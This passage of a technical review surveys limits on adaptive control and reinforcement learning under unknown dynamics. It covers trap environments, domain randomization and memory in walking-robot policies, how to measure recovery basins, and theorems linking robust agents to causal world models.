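| 3 | 10, 100, 1,000, 1,000, 1 |
| 4 | 10, 100, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 10, 100, 10⁵, 10¹⁵, 10⁵⁰ |

As in the linear system, larger states are more informative. At b = 3, the information becomes sufficient to offset the growth, and the state falls back to the noise level. At b = 4, the exponent doubles at every step, so each new state requires more precision than the previous one provided. The exponents can keep growing only if z² − bz + b = 0 has a real solution, which requires b ≥ 4. Guo's condition for several unknown multipliers reduces to the same polynomial when there is only one multiplier.

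The estimate of *a* still converges to the true value during such an escape, so identifying the environment accurately doesn't guarantee recovery.

Even below the critical value, the state can grow very large before it comes back. At b = 3.9, the same approximation gives a peak of about 10¹³⁷, and a machine that breaks when its state exceeds some limit would break long before reaching that peak.

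The limit also depends on f growing this fast almost everywhere. Liu and Li proved that a policy can still control the system when f grows exponentially over most of the number line, as long as f grows more slowly than x⁴ on some fixed fraction of the line, however small. The noise eventually puts the state in the regions of slower growth several times in a row, which gives the policy a chance to regain control.

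### The kind of ignorance matters

*A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) showed that the critical value falls from 4 to 3 if the policy also doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the state. Earlier work had found the same for bounded disturbances. The condition has the same form as before, with b + 1 in place of b. Below the limit, Liu's policy sends rapidly growing pulses to learn the ratio of a to the strength of its actions. The pulses cause large peaks but take up a shrinking share of the time, and Liu judges a run by its long-run average.

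Not knowing the exponent b as well can lower the critical value. In *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026), the disturbances are bounded and both a and b are unknown. The critical value is 3√3/2, or about 2.6, if b can lie anywhere in an interval, but it is still 4 if b is one of a finite list of known candidates.

For example, when a can be anywhere in some interval, a policy can handle a family in which the exponent b is either 3 or 3.001, but no policy can handle every b from 3 to 3.001. This is because a slightly larger b can look like a slightly larger a at the states observed so far and still behave differently at larger ones. With a continuous range of exponents, many combinations of a and b fit any one observation. The width of a family is therefore a poor guide to whether one policy can recover throughout it.

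### An unknown function

A policy may not know even the form of the dynamics. Guo's survey covers the system

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t),

where the disturbances are bounded and f can be any function whose slope is at most L. (More precisely, f may change by at most L times the distance between two states, plus a constant, so it can also have small jumps.) If L is below 1, the state stays bounded with no control at all. With the best use of memory, a policy can handle every such f if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, for any policy and any starting state, some function in the family makes the state unbounded.

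The successful policy finds the earlier state closest to the present one and uses the value of f there as an estimate of f at the present state. It cancels this estimate and aims for the middle of the range of states visited so far. If the two states are a distance d apart, and we ignore the disturbances and the constant, the policy misses the middle by at most L·d.

A miss causes trouble only when it lands outside the visited range. Suppose the range has length D and its newest point lies d beyond all the others. The next state can then extend the range by at most L·d − D/2. Starting with D = 1 and d = 1, the largest possible extensions at L = 2 are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.375, after which the range is 5.625 long and the next miss falls inside it. At L = 3, the largest possible extensions are 2.5, 5.75, 12.625 and so on, and the range can keep growing forever. Endless growth is possible only when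 L + 1/2 ≥ 2√L, which for slopes above 1 means L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

A policy can handle more variation in dynamics if it acts more often. When a system moves continuously and the policy measures it and updates its action every h seconds, the limit depends on L·h, where L now bounds how fast the unknown dynamics can grow with the state. Guo reports that a stabilizing policy exists if L·h is below about 1.39, and that none exists if it is above 7.53. The survey left the cases between these values open. With L = 10 per second, ten measurements a second are enough and one a second is too few.

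### More dimensions

Guo's survey listed systems with many state variables as an open problem. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) proved that an exact critical slope exists for every dimension d, even when the unknown function mixes all the variables.

Liu treats the problem as a game in which an opponent invents the function during the run. After each action, the opponent chooses the function's value at the current state, subject to the slope limit L, and wins if the state grows without bound. For any L, a theorem about infinite games guarantees that either the policy or the opponent has a winning strategy. Raising L can only help the opponent, so the winner changes at a single value of L. When the opponent wins, the values it chose form one fixed function on which the policy would have failed. Unlike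 failures with an unknown multiplier, these need no disturbances, because the opponent can keep moving the state to where the policy has never observed the function.

The critical slope never rises as dimensions are added. In two dimensions it is at least 1.4, though its exact value is unknown. It is below 1.141 in 100 dimensions and below 1.01975 in 1,000, and in d dimensions it is approximately 1 + (log d)/(2d) when d is large. On a line, the visited states soon surround the middle, but in a space with many dimensions the opponent can keep finding directions nearly perpendicular to those already explored. The nearest earlier state therefore remains far away, and the policy learns little from it.

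Slopes below 1 need no control, so in 1,000 dimensions memory raises the largest slope a policy can handle by less than 2%. This severely limits recovery without prior knowledge, but the limit applies to a family containing every function up to a given slope. A robot with a hundred joints and three unknown masses belongs to a far smaller family, and its policy can use the laws of mechanics to predict what happens in states it has never visited.

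### Dynamics that switch without warning

All these limits concern dynamics that stay fixed during a run. Guo also gives an exact limit for a linear system that switches between two modes:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

A is either A1 or A2, and changes from one to the other with probability p at each step. The policy knows A1, A2 and p, but it can't see the current mode. Some policy keeps the average square of the state bounded if and only if

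(A2 − A1)²·p(1 − p) < 1.

When the state is large, the noise is relatively small, so the step just taken reveals which mode was active. But the policy has to act before it can tell whether the mode has changed again. To minimize the average square of the state, it cancels the probability-weighted average of the two possible outcomes. The remaining spread around that average multiplies the average square by (A2 − A1)²·p(1 − p) at each step. The first factor measures how much the modes differ, and p(1 − p) measures how hard it is to predict the next one.

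Suppose the modes are 0 and 3, and the last step was in mode 0. Ignoring noise, the results are:

| p | Best action | Next state if the mode stays | Next state if it switches | Change in average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3x | −0.3x (90%) | 2.7x (10%) | × 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −1.5x | −1.5x (50%) | 1.5x (50%) | × 2.25 |
| 0.9 | −2.7x | −2.7x (10%) | 0.3x (90%) | × 0.81 |

The system is manageable if p is below about 0.127 or above about 0.873. Rare switching is manageable because the last mode is usually still active, and near-regular alternation is just as manageable because the policy can expect a change. The worst case is p = 0.5, where past modes don't help predict the next one.

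If A1 and A2 differ by less than 2, the condition holds for every p, and a fixed rule that cancels the value halfway between them is enough. If they differ by 10, p must be below about 0.0101 or above about 0.9899.

This limit depends heavily on how one defines success. With modes 0 and 3 and p = 0.5, under a policy that does nothing, mode 0 returns the state to the level of the noise on half of all steps, so every run keeps returning with probability 1. The average square is infinite only because of rare long stretches in mode 3. The chance of ten such steps in a row is about 1 in 1,000, but they multiply the state by 59,049. This system is acceptable if success requires only eventual return to the target, but not if the machine breaks at a state of 10,000. The escapes at b ≥ 4 are worse because the state never comes back.

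### Actions that cannot be undone

No policy can handle some families, even ones with only two environments and no noise. Suppose a robot stands in front of two closed doors. In one environment, its dock is behind the left door and an open lift shaft is behind the right. In the other, the two are swapped. The doors look and sound the same, and the robot can't climb out of the shaft.

A robot that knows which environment it is in always reaches the dock, so the starting state is in some policy's basin in each environment. But no single policy always reaches the dock in both. Memory doesn't help because the only informative observation comes after the fatal step. Choosing a door at random gives the robot a 1/2 probability of reaching the dock in each environment, and no policy can guarantee more. If the robot could first roll a ball through a door, a single policy could always reach the dock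 in both environments.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses an equivalent example with two environments. In each, one first action leads to maximal reward forever ("heaven") and the other leads to none ("hell"), but which action leads to which is swapped between the environments. The paper concludes that no universal agent can approach the best possible average reward in every environment.

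One response is to adopt a weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as any agent could from its current position. But *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) points out that an agent that enters an inescapable hell then counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would be any better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step, which also meets the standard.

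Even this weak standard can be dangerous to pursue. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to meet a strong form of it in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 such an agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation. That name is debatable, since a good safety barrier could also prevent an agent from destroying itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it couldn't destroy itself.

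The proof considers a sequence of actions that the agent has stopped trying. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment must therefore keep trying every sequence for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

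*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal, because any trap might contain a hidden reward.

An agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs can choose not to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops experimenting. This is sensible, but if the second action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out.

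Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. They also describe a result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many observable states, in which the agent takes an action only after seeing the mentor take it in the same state. Neither result contradicts the example of the doors, because a mentor who knows the shaft's location supplies the missing observation. The guarantee then depends on the mentor avoiding the traps.

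### Why "all environments" is too many

The worst-case restatement can't cover every possible environment, because success is impossible in some of them. Hutter likewise remarks in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that including every environment leads "at best to negative results".

Removing the environments where success is impossible doesn't solve the problem. Each of the two environments with doors is easy on its own, but no policy can handle both. There is therefore no largest manageable family for a definition to adopt, and someone has to decide which of the two to leave out.

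Removing traps doesn't guarantee recovery either. In the system with an unknown multiplier a, no state is a trap for a policy that knows a, because the action −a·f(x) returns any state to the noise level in one step. Yet at b = 5, no policy that doesn't know a can guarantee recovery. In such families, whether recovery is possible also depends on how fast errors grow compared with how fast the policy learns.

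Hutter proved a positive result about self-optimizing policies, whose average reward approaches the best achievable in every environment of a chosen family. If any such policy exists, then the policy that maximizes expected reward under a mixture of the environments, each with a positive weight, is also self-optimizing. The mixture policy's weighted average shortfall from the best achievable reward can't exceed the other policy's, and its shortfall in any one environment is at most that average divided by the environment's weight. If the average shortfall is 0.0001 and an environment has weight 0.01, the shortfall there is at most 0.01. As the average approaches zero, so does the shortfall in every environment.

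Suitable families include ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption hides the most important dangers, and that methods that rely on it may fail catastrophically when it is false. For example, a robot that learns by falling on a flat floor would be destroyed if it learned the same way at the top of a lift shaft.

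The milder restatement sets a minimum probability of recovery instead. If either door is equally likely to be the safe one, every policy that opens a door recovers with probability 1/2, so a threshold of 0.95 would still exclude them all. If the dock is behind the left door in 99% of buildings, a policy that always goes left passes, although it has learned nothing about the building it is in and falls down the shaft in the other 1%.

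## What trained policies do under dynamics they have not met

The policies in the worked examples were hand-written formulas. Policies for walking robots are usually trained in simulation, often with domain randomization, and nobody programs them to estimate anything. They may still learn to identify their environment if doing so earns more reward in training.

### Why randomized training rewards memory

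*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models domain randomization over a family of M environments. One of them is the real world, but the policy isn't told which, and it is trained to maximize average reward over all M. The sim-to-real gap is the reward the best policy for the real environment would earn there, minus the reward the trained policy earns there. If each step gives a reward of at most 1, the gap over H steps can't exceed H.

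A lamp with two buttons shows why memory matters. Only the left button lights the lamp in one environment, and only the right button lights it in the other. Each press lights it for one step at most, and each lit step earns a reward of 1. A fixed rule chooses a button based on whether the lamp is lit, without using the last press, so no fixed rule can keep the lamp lit for much more than half the time in both environments. A policy that remembers its last press can switch buttons if the lamp stays dark, so it loses at most one step. Over 1,000 steps, it guarantees a reward of 999, compared with about 500 for the best fixed rule.

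Chen and colleagues proved that with both randomization and memory, the gap grows no faster than about √H. Making a run 100 times longer therefore raises the bound on total loss about tenfold and cuts the bound on loss per step to about a tenth. If, for each pair of environments, some action clearly distinguishes the two, the gap grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of H. Without memory, the worst-case loss can stay proportional to H, as in the lamp example.

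The proof uses the same argument as Hutter's result about mixtures of environments. If some policy first tests its environment, acts on what it finds, and loses at most C in each of the M environments, then the trained policy loses at most M·C in each of them. With M = 100 and C = 5, this guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 500.

The theory also has conditions that a real robot may not meet. A policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded average time, which excludes traps such as the lift shaft. If there are infinitely many environments, training must sample environments close to the real one often enough, because the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of doing so. The real world must also belong to the simulated set, and the theorems give no guarantee if it doesn't.

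Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the bound for clearly distinguishable environments. They also studied fitting the distribution to recorded data from the real system, and proved that under certain conditions the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. However, a policy trained on a very narrow distribution gains little from learning to identify its environment. If the robot later picks up a heavy load, that policy may recover less well than one trained on a wider range.

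*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies linear rules with a short memory, such as the one that stabilized both a = 1.5 and a = 3.5, and proves that a standard training method converges when it searches among them.

### A walking policy that remembers its falls

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) tested memory in walking robots by training one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots, which included two-legged and four-legged designs, with and without wheels. The robots differed in their joints and proportions, and in quantities such as mass and motor response. The policy received no description of the body it was controlling.

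LocoFormer is a transformer that can use a record of its recent observations and actions, covering about 18 seconds in a six-layer version. The record remains when a robot falls and starts again, and training rewards the policy for its total performance over all attempts. A fall can therefore increase the total reward if it helps the next attempt.

Liu and colleagues then tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots it hadn't trained on. They ran each robot in 1,000 environments with rough ground and strongly randomized physics, and scored from 0 to 1 how far it moved towards a random goal. The table also gives the scores for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

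| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of adaptation | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short-memory transformer, given a description of the robot | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer almost matches the specialists, but the table doesn't prove that memory is the reason. The recurrent network also has memory, in the form of a summary of the past that it passes from each step to the next. It trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer and still scored low, so having a memory isn't enough. The short-memory transformer has less history than LocoFormer but also receives a description of the robot, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

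The clearest evidence for memory comes from comparing LocoFormer with itself before and after the five seconds, since its weights stay the same. The average rises by only 0.02, but the figure for TRON1 rises by 0.09. In simulation, TRON1 falls in its early attempts and walks steadily by the fourth.

The spread of the scores suggests that most failures are nearly total. TRON1's initial scores average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the maximum of about 0.34 possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. For the spread to be that wide, most runs must score close to 1 and most of the others close to 0. The robot therefore usually walks well but fails badly in perhaps one run in eight, so its family-wide basin could be small.

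In another test, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of the randomization and recorded how long generated robots stayed up during six-second runs on rough ground, with 50,000 runs for each setting. All four kinds of robot stayed up longer when the policy had more time to adapt beforehand. In this test, information gathered during the run helped under dynamics outside the training range.

They also changed real robots while the robots were walking. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and when they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third.

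These demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but Liu and colleagues report no success rates for them. All three researchers work for Skild AI, a robotics company with a commercial interest in the method, and they trained the competing policies themselves. An independent group could make the comparison more convincing by tuning the recurrent network as carefully as the transformer.

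### Wider recovery without identification

A policy can also cope with unfamiliar dynamics by being robust. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) presents RAPO, a method that trains policies against unfavourable conditions. RAPO gives more weight to simulated environments where the current policy does badly, and it makes the training targets more pessimistic, as if each action were more likely to have a bad result. The policies depend only on the current state, so they retain no information about θ from earlier steps.

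The main test used a simulated two-legged walker. During training, its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque varied between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values. Kim and Sreenath then tested each parameter from 0.5 to 1.5. Values between 0.8 and 1.2 test interpolation within the training range, and the others test extrapolation. Outside the range, the performance of a policy trained without randomization collapsed. Ordinary domain randomization only slowed the decline, while RAPO lost much less performance.

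Returns began to fall inside the training range of parameters, near its extremes. Outside the range, performance didn't always get worse with distance. For example, RAPO did better with inertia at 0.5 than at 0.6. The training range is therefore a poor estimate of the range in which a policy recovers.

Kim and Sreenath changed only one parameter at a time. With 11 values for each of four parameters, their sweeps cover 41 different settings. Testing every combination would require 14,641. A walker that can handle either 1.5 times the mass or half the torque may not handle both together.

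In a second, harder test, a simulated four-rotor drone had to guide a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, while the test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with random forces up to twice as large. The average error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm with RAPO and from 7.8 to 14.6 cm with ordinary domain randomization. The drone never crashed with RAPO, but it crashed 12% of the time with domain randomization and 40% of the time after training without randomization.

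The crash rates are imprecise because, according to Kim and Sreenath, they come from only 20 runs. A system that crashes 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. (A rate of 12% also can't come from exactly 20 runs.) The errors cover only runs without a crash, which makes the policies that crashed most look better than they are.

RAPO's theoretical justification for ignoring past observations doesn't apply to these tests. The theory lets an opponent choose the worst dynamics afresh for each state and action, so earlier observations don't help predict what comes next. In the tests, the parameters stayed constant throughout each run, as Kim and Sreenath acknowledge, so a policy with memory could have learned them. The results therefore show that a policy can extrapolate without identifying the dynamics, but not that identifying them would have been useless.

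### Whether success shows that a policy inferred anything

A policy may succeed under many dynamics because it infers which one it faces, or because one rule works for all of them. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that helps distinguish these explanations. The measure, "predictive headroom", is how much knowing θ improves a prediction of the next state when the current state and action are already known. When headroom is low, remembering the past can add little to the prediction.

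The experiment used 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three simple environments. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. The table shows how much information θ adds, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Environment | At a standard set of states | At the states visited | At the states visited, allowing for what they reveal about θ |
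|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. In Resistance, predictions are similar everywhere under all the possible dynamics. In Wind, the dynamics differ greatly, but the wind soon blows the agent towards one side, so the agent's position shows the wind's direction. In Attractor, the point's position and velocity show the corner in the same way.

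To check this, Smirnov and colleagues repeatedly moved the agent to a random state without changing θ. In Wind, a reset every ten steps raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and a reset every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting only the position every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, but resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. The velocity had preserved information about past forces. So a fixed rule can respond to θ without memory of its own, as the rule with alternating bands did by using the size of the state.

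These results concern prediction under random actions, and Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies. High headroom doesn't prove that control requires identification. In the linear example, suppose x = 1 and a is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. Learning a removes the one bit of uncertainty about the next state, but the rule u = −2x brings the state to zero for either value of a.

A test of identification in control therefore needs environments that require different actions. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks for this purpose in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They call dynamics "overlapping" if one policy without memory or knowledge of θ can do well under all of them, as with moderate changes in gravity. In most of their non-overlapping tasks, a hidden setting reverses or swaps the controls.

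On the overlapping tasks, a memoryless policy trained with domain randomization scored 0.71 and Amago, a recurrent policy, scored 0.73. On the non-overlapping tasks, the memoryless policy fell to 0.41, while Amago stayed at 0.73. Amago is also larger and uses a different learning algorithm, but those advantages added at most 0.02 to its score on the overlapping tasks, so they probably don't explain a difference of 0.32. The result is consistent with the theory of reversed controls.

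Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, made a cleaner comparison by giving or withholding the history of earlier attempts while keeping the part of the policy that chooses actions the same. Their robot arm had to handle objects with hidden properties, such as a bar with an unknown centre of mass. With the history, it needed fewer attempts on all five tasks. Their own method, SCOUT, which revises an internal estimate whenever an action has an unexpected result, needed fewer still.

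### Inside the range, outside it, and during a change

Interpolation can be harder than extrapolation. Suppose a policy has trained with control strengths of 1 and −1. A strength of 0 lies between them, but the controls then do nothing, so no policy can succeed. A strength of 1.2 lies outside the range but may require almost no change in behaviour. When several parameters vary, a policy may also face a new combination of values that it has seen separately in training.

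LocoFormer's ten robots included both cases. Most belonged to familiar types, but the Berkeley Humanoid had a combination of hip angles that the training generator couldn't produce. LocoFormer still scored 0.98 on it at once. For dynamics outside the training range, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) instead adapts a trained walking policy to one target, using a learned model of the target's dynamics. Adaptation changes the policy's weights, so the adapted policy's success doesn't measure the original policy's basin.

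Most tests also keep θ constant during a run. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, changed the dynamics during training episodes but tested the policies only under constant dynamics. In a racing game where the policy couldn't observe the position of its car's load, the best schedule of changes raised the score from about 104 to 592. They picked that schedule from many after seeing the test scores, which biases the comparison in its favour over the constant baseline. When the policy could observe the load's position, it failed with or without the changes, so giving a policy θ doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use it.

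When the dynamics change during a run, memory can mislead a policy. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that neither a high average return nor success on new tasks shows that a policy can adapt to such changes. For example, a robot that falls in the five seconds after each change and walks for the other 95 scores 95%, even though it falls after every change. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly a policy recovers after a change and how much outdated evidence harms it.

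The locking of LocoFormer's wheels is a real change of this kind, and the policy adapted both when the wheels locked and when they unlocked. A limited memory may help because old evidence eventually drops out of it, whereas Ho's midpoint policy keeps old evidence.

### How to measure the basin

A direct test would measure recovery across starting states and θ, and would vary the policy's memory with everything else held fixed. In the linear system, for example, suppose a = 3.5 and the system breaks if |x| exceeds 10. The policy is u = −â·x, where â is its estimate of a from the latest step, or 0 if its memory is empty. A push moves the state to x, and the next state is (3.5 − â)·x. After that step, â equals a and the policy returns the state to zero.

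| Memory at the moment of the push | Estimate â | Largest \|x\| from which the system recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.5 | 10 |
| Erased | 0 | 2.86 |
| Taken from a run with a = −3.5 | −3.5 | 1.43 |

The weights and the dynamics are the same in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from memory. For the fixed rule u = −2x at a = 2.5, all three rows would show 10, because that rule has no memory to erase or swap. The result also depends on which run the swapped memory comes from. Memory from a run with a = 3 would do no harm here, since the next state would be only half of x.

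For a walking robot, the experimenter would first define the target, such as walking upright at the requested speed for five seconds, and set a time limit for reaching it. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) defines a set much like B(θ) for robots, but includes every state from which the robot has some chance of reaching the target. The experimenter would need to include only states from which the robot recovers reliably.

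The experimenter would then choose combinations of parameters inside the training range, near its edges and outside it. Under each combination, the robot would walk long enough to fill its memory before receiving pushes of different sizes and directions. Each push would be repeated with four versions of the memory:

- the robot's own memory
- an empty memory
- memory from another run under the same dynamics
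- memory from a run under different dynamics

The third version is needed because memory may also hold information about the state, such as which foot is about to land. Replacing the memory could therefore make the robot stumble even if the policy had inferred nothing about θ. To avoid this, the memory should come from a point in the donor run where the robot is at the same point in its stride. If memory from the same dynamics does no harm but memory from different dynamics shrinks the basin, the policy is using what it has inferred about θ.

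Smirnov and colleagues' results also suggest that the state at the moment of the push should be the same under all the dynamics. Otherwise, the policy might infer θ from the robot's position and velocity even after its memory is gone. The experiment should also include a fixed rule trained on the same family, and a specialist for each environment to show which pushes are survivable at all. With 25 combinations of parameters, 200 pushes and four versions of the memory, each policy would need 20,000 runs, and each recovery rate would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. LocoFormer's main comparison already used 10,000 simulated environments for each policy.

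Existing studies have separately done most parts of this work. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated the basins of learned controllers in a system with four state variables, using nearly 81,000 starting states. It concentrated on the outer boundary and assumed that states near the centre recover if those around them do, so it could have missed holes in the basin.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to the memory test in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained recurrent policies on randomly generated mazes and video games, and carried the memory over from one attempt to the next. After a few attempts at a new maze, both the route and the contents of memory settled into a repeating cycle. When the researchers disturbed either one, the system returned to the cycle.

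The experimenters also inserted the part of memory that corresponded to the best route and randomized the rest. The agent typically settled on the route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomized only that part, the advantage disappeared. So the agent was using information about its particular maze, stored in a part of memory the experimenters could locate.

| Study | Changes to the dynamics | Changes to the state | Changes to memory |
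|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | New robots, doubled randomization, joints and wheels locked during a run | Random goals and rough ground | Five seconds of experience added |
| Kim and Sreenath | Parameters inside and outside the training range | Random forces on the quadrotor | None |
| *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* | No sweep across a family | Nearly 81,000 starting states | None |
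| Li, Wu and colleagues | New mazes and game levels | Disturbances during a run | Disturbed, inserted and partly randomized |

None of these studies varied the contents of the policy's memory and measured how large a push the policy could survive under each θ. Li, Wu and colleagues inserted memory that suited the maze but didn't report inserting memory from a different maze. That swap would show how much a wrong belief about the environment shrinks the basin.

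## Whether wide recovery requires an internal model of the environments

A policy that recovers across a family of dynamics may need to contain something that a policy for a single environment does not need, such as a model of how the environment responds to actions. If so, the two policies differ in kind as well as in basin width.

### The agent structure conjecture and the lookup table

According to the agent structure conjecture, a system that reliably steers many different environments towards a target very probably has the internal parts of an agent. These parts are a model of the world that the system updates from observations, a representation of its goal, and a planning process that uses the model to choose actions. The conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement, because its supporters haven't settled on exact definitions of these parts.

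The "good regulator theorem", which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970, does not settle the matter, though people often summarize it as proof that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function could give the same action in every state.

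The main worry about the conjecture is that a lookup table can imitate any policy. The table lists an action for every possible history of observations, so it has the same basin as the policy under every dynamics without doing any planning. If a policy receives one bit at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. A proof of the conjecture would have to exclude such tables, perhaps by limiting the length of a policy's description.

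Another way to exclude tables is to let the environment grow forever. Suppose a table has finitely many entries and gives the same default action for every history it doesn't list. If each entry includes the starting state and the goal, the table covers only finitely many tasks. On all the others, it does exactly as well as a policy that always takes the default action. So if a policy's expected number of successes grows faster than that of every constant policy, the policy can't be such a table.

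Suppose this better policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. It must then take at least two different actions after arbitrarily long inputs, so it needs loops among its states that keep track of something about the input. This requires very little structure. A two-state machine that takes one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number meets the requirement without modeling anything.

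### What a mouse's choices reveal

Stronger results use regret, the expected reward of the best policy for an environment minus that of the agent's policy. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent with low regret under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

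A version of the mouse example shows how the proof works. Suppose the floor is no longer icy, so the mouse always arrives at the side it chooses. A machine puts the cheese on either the left or the right. The probability that it chooses the right is 0.8 if a lamp is on and 0.6 if the lamp is off. An observer knows that the mouse wants the cheese but doesn't know these probabilities.

The experimenter sets the lamp and tells the mouse its setting and a number m. With probability m, the machine places the cheese as usual. Otherwise, the experimenter puts it on the left.

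With the lamp on, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.8m if it goes right and 1 − 0.8m if it goes left, so its best choice flips from left to right at m = 0.625. With the lamp off, the best choice flips at m = 0.833. An observer who sees the mouse's choice flip at m can calculate the machine's probability as 1/(2m), which gives 0.8 with the lamp on and 0.6 with it off. From this difference, the observer can tell that the lamp influences the cheese.

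A mouse that ignores the lamp can't have very low regret. At m = 0.714, going right is better by 0.143 if the lamp is on, and going left is better by 0.143 if it is off. A mouse that makes the same choice in both cases has a regret of 0.143 in one of them. (Choosing at random can roughly halve the larger regret, but can't remove it.)

The observer can infer less from an imperfect mouse. The table shows what the observer can still infer if the mouse may flip anywhere that keeps its regret within a limit.

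| Largest regret | Estimate with the lamp on | Estimate with the lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.73–0.89 | 0.55–0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.67–1 | 0.50–0.75 |

At a regret of 0.1, the ranges don't overlap, so the lamp must affect the cheese. At 0.2 they overlap, so the observer can't be sure that the lamp has any effect.

Richens and Everitt mix two changes to the environment that call for different actions, find the mixture at which the agent's choice flips, and calculate a probability from it. They repeat this for every variable that influences the reward, including variables the agent never observes. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. They also prove the converse,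 that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

### Conditions on the family

The theorem requires a very rich family of environments. The agent must have low regret when any variable is fixed or shifted, and under every probabilistic mixture of such changes. A walking policy trained with different masses and frictions meets only a small part of this requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less.

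The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward. The mouse satisfies this assumption because its choice doesn't move the cheese, but a robot that pushes a vase violates it. The assumption excludes most steering problems. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

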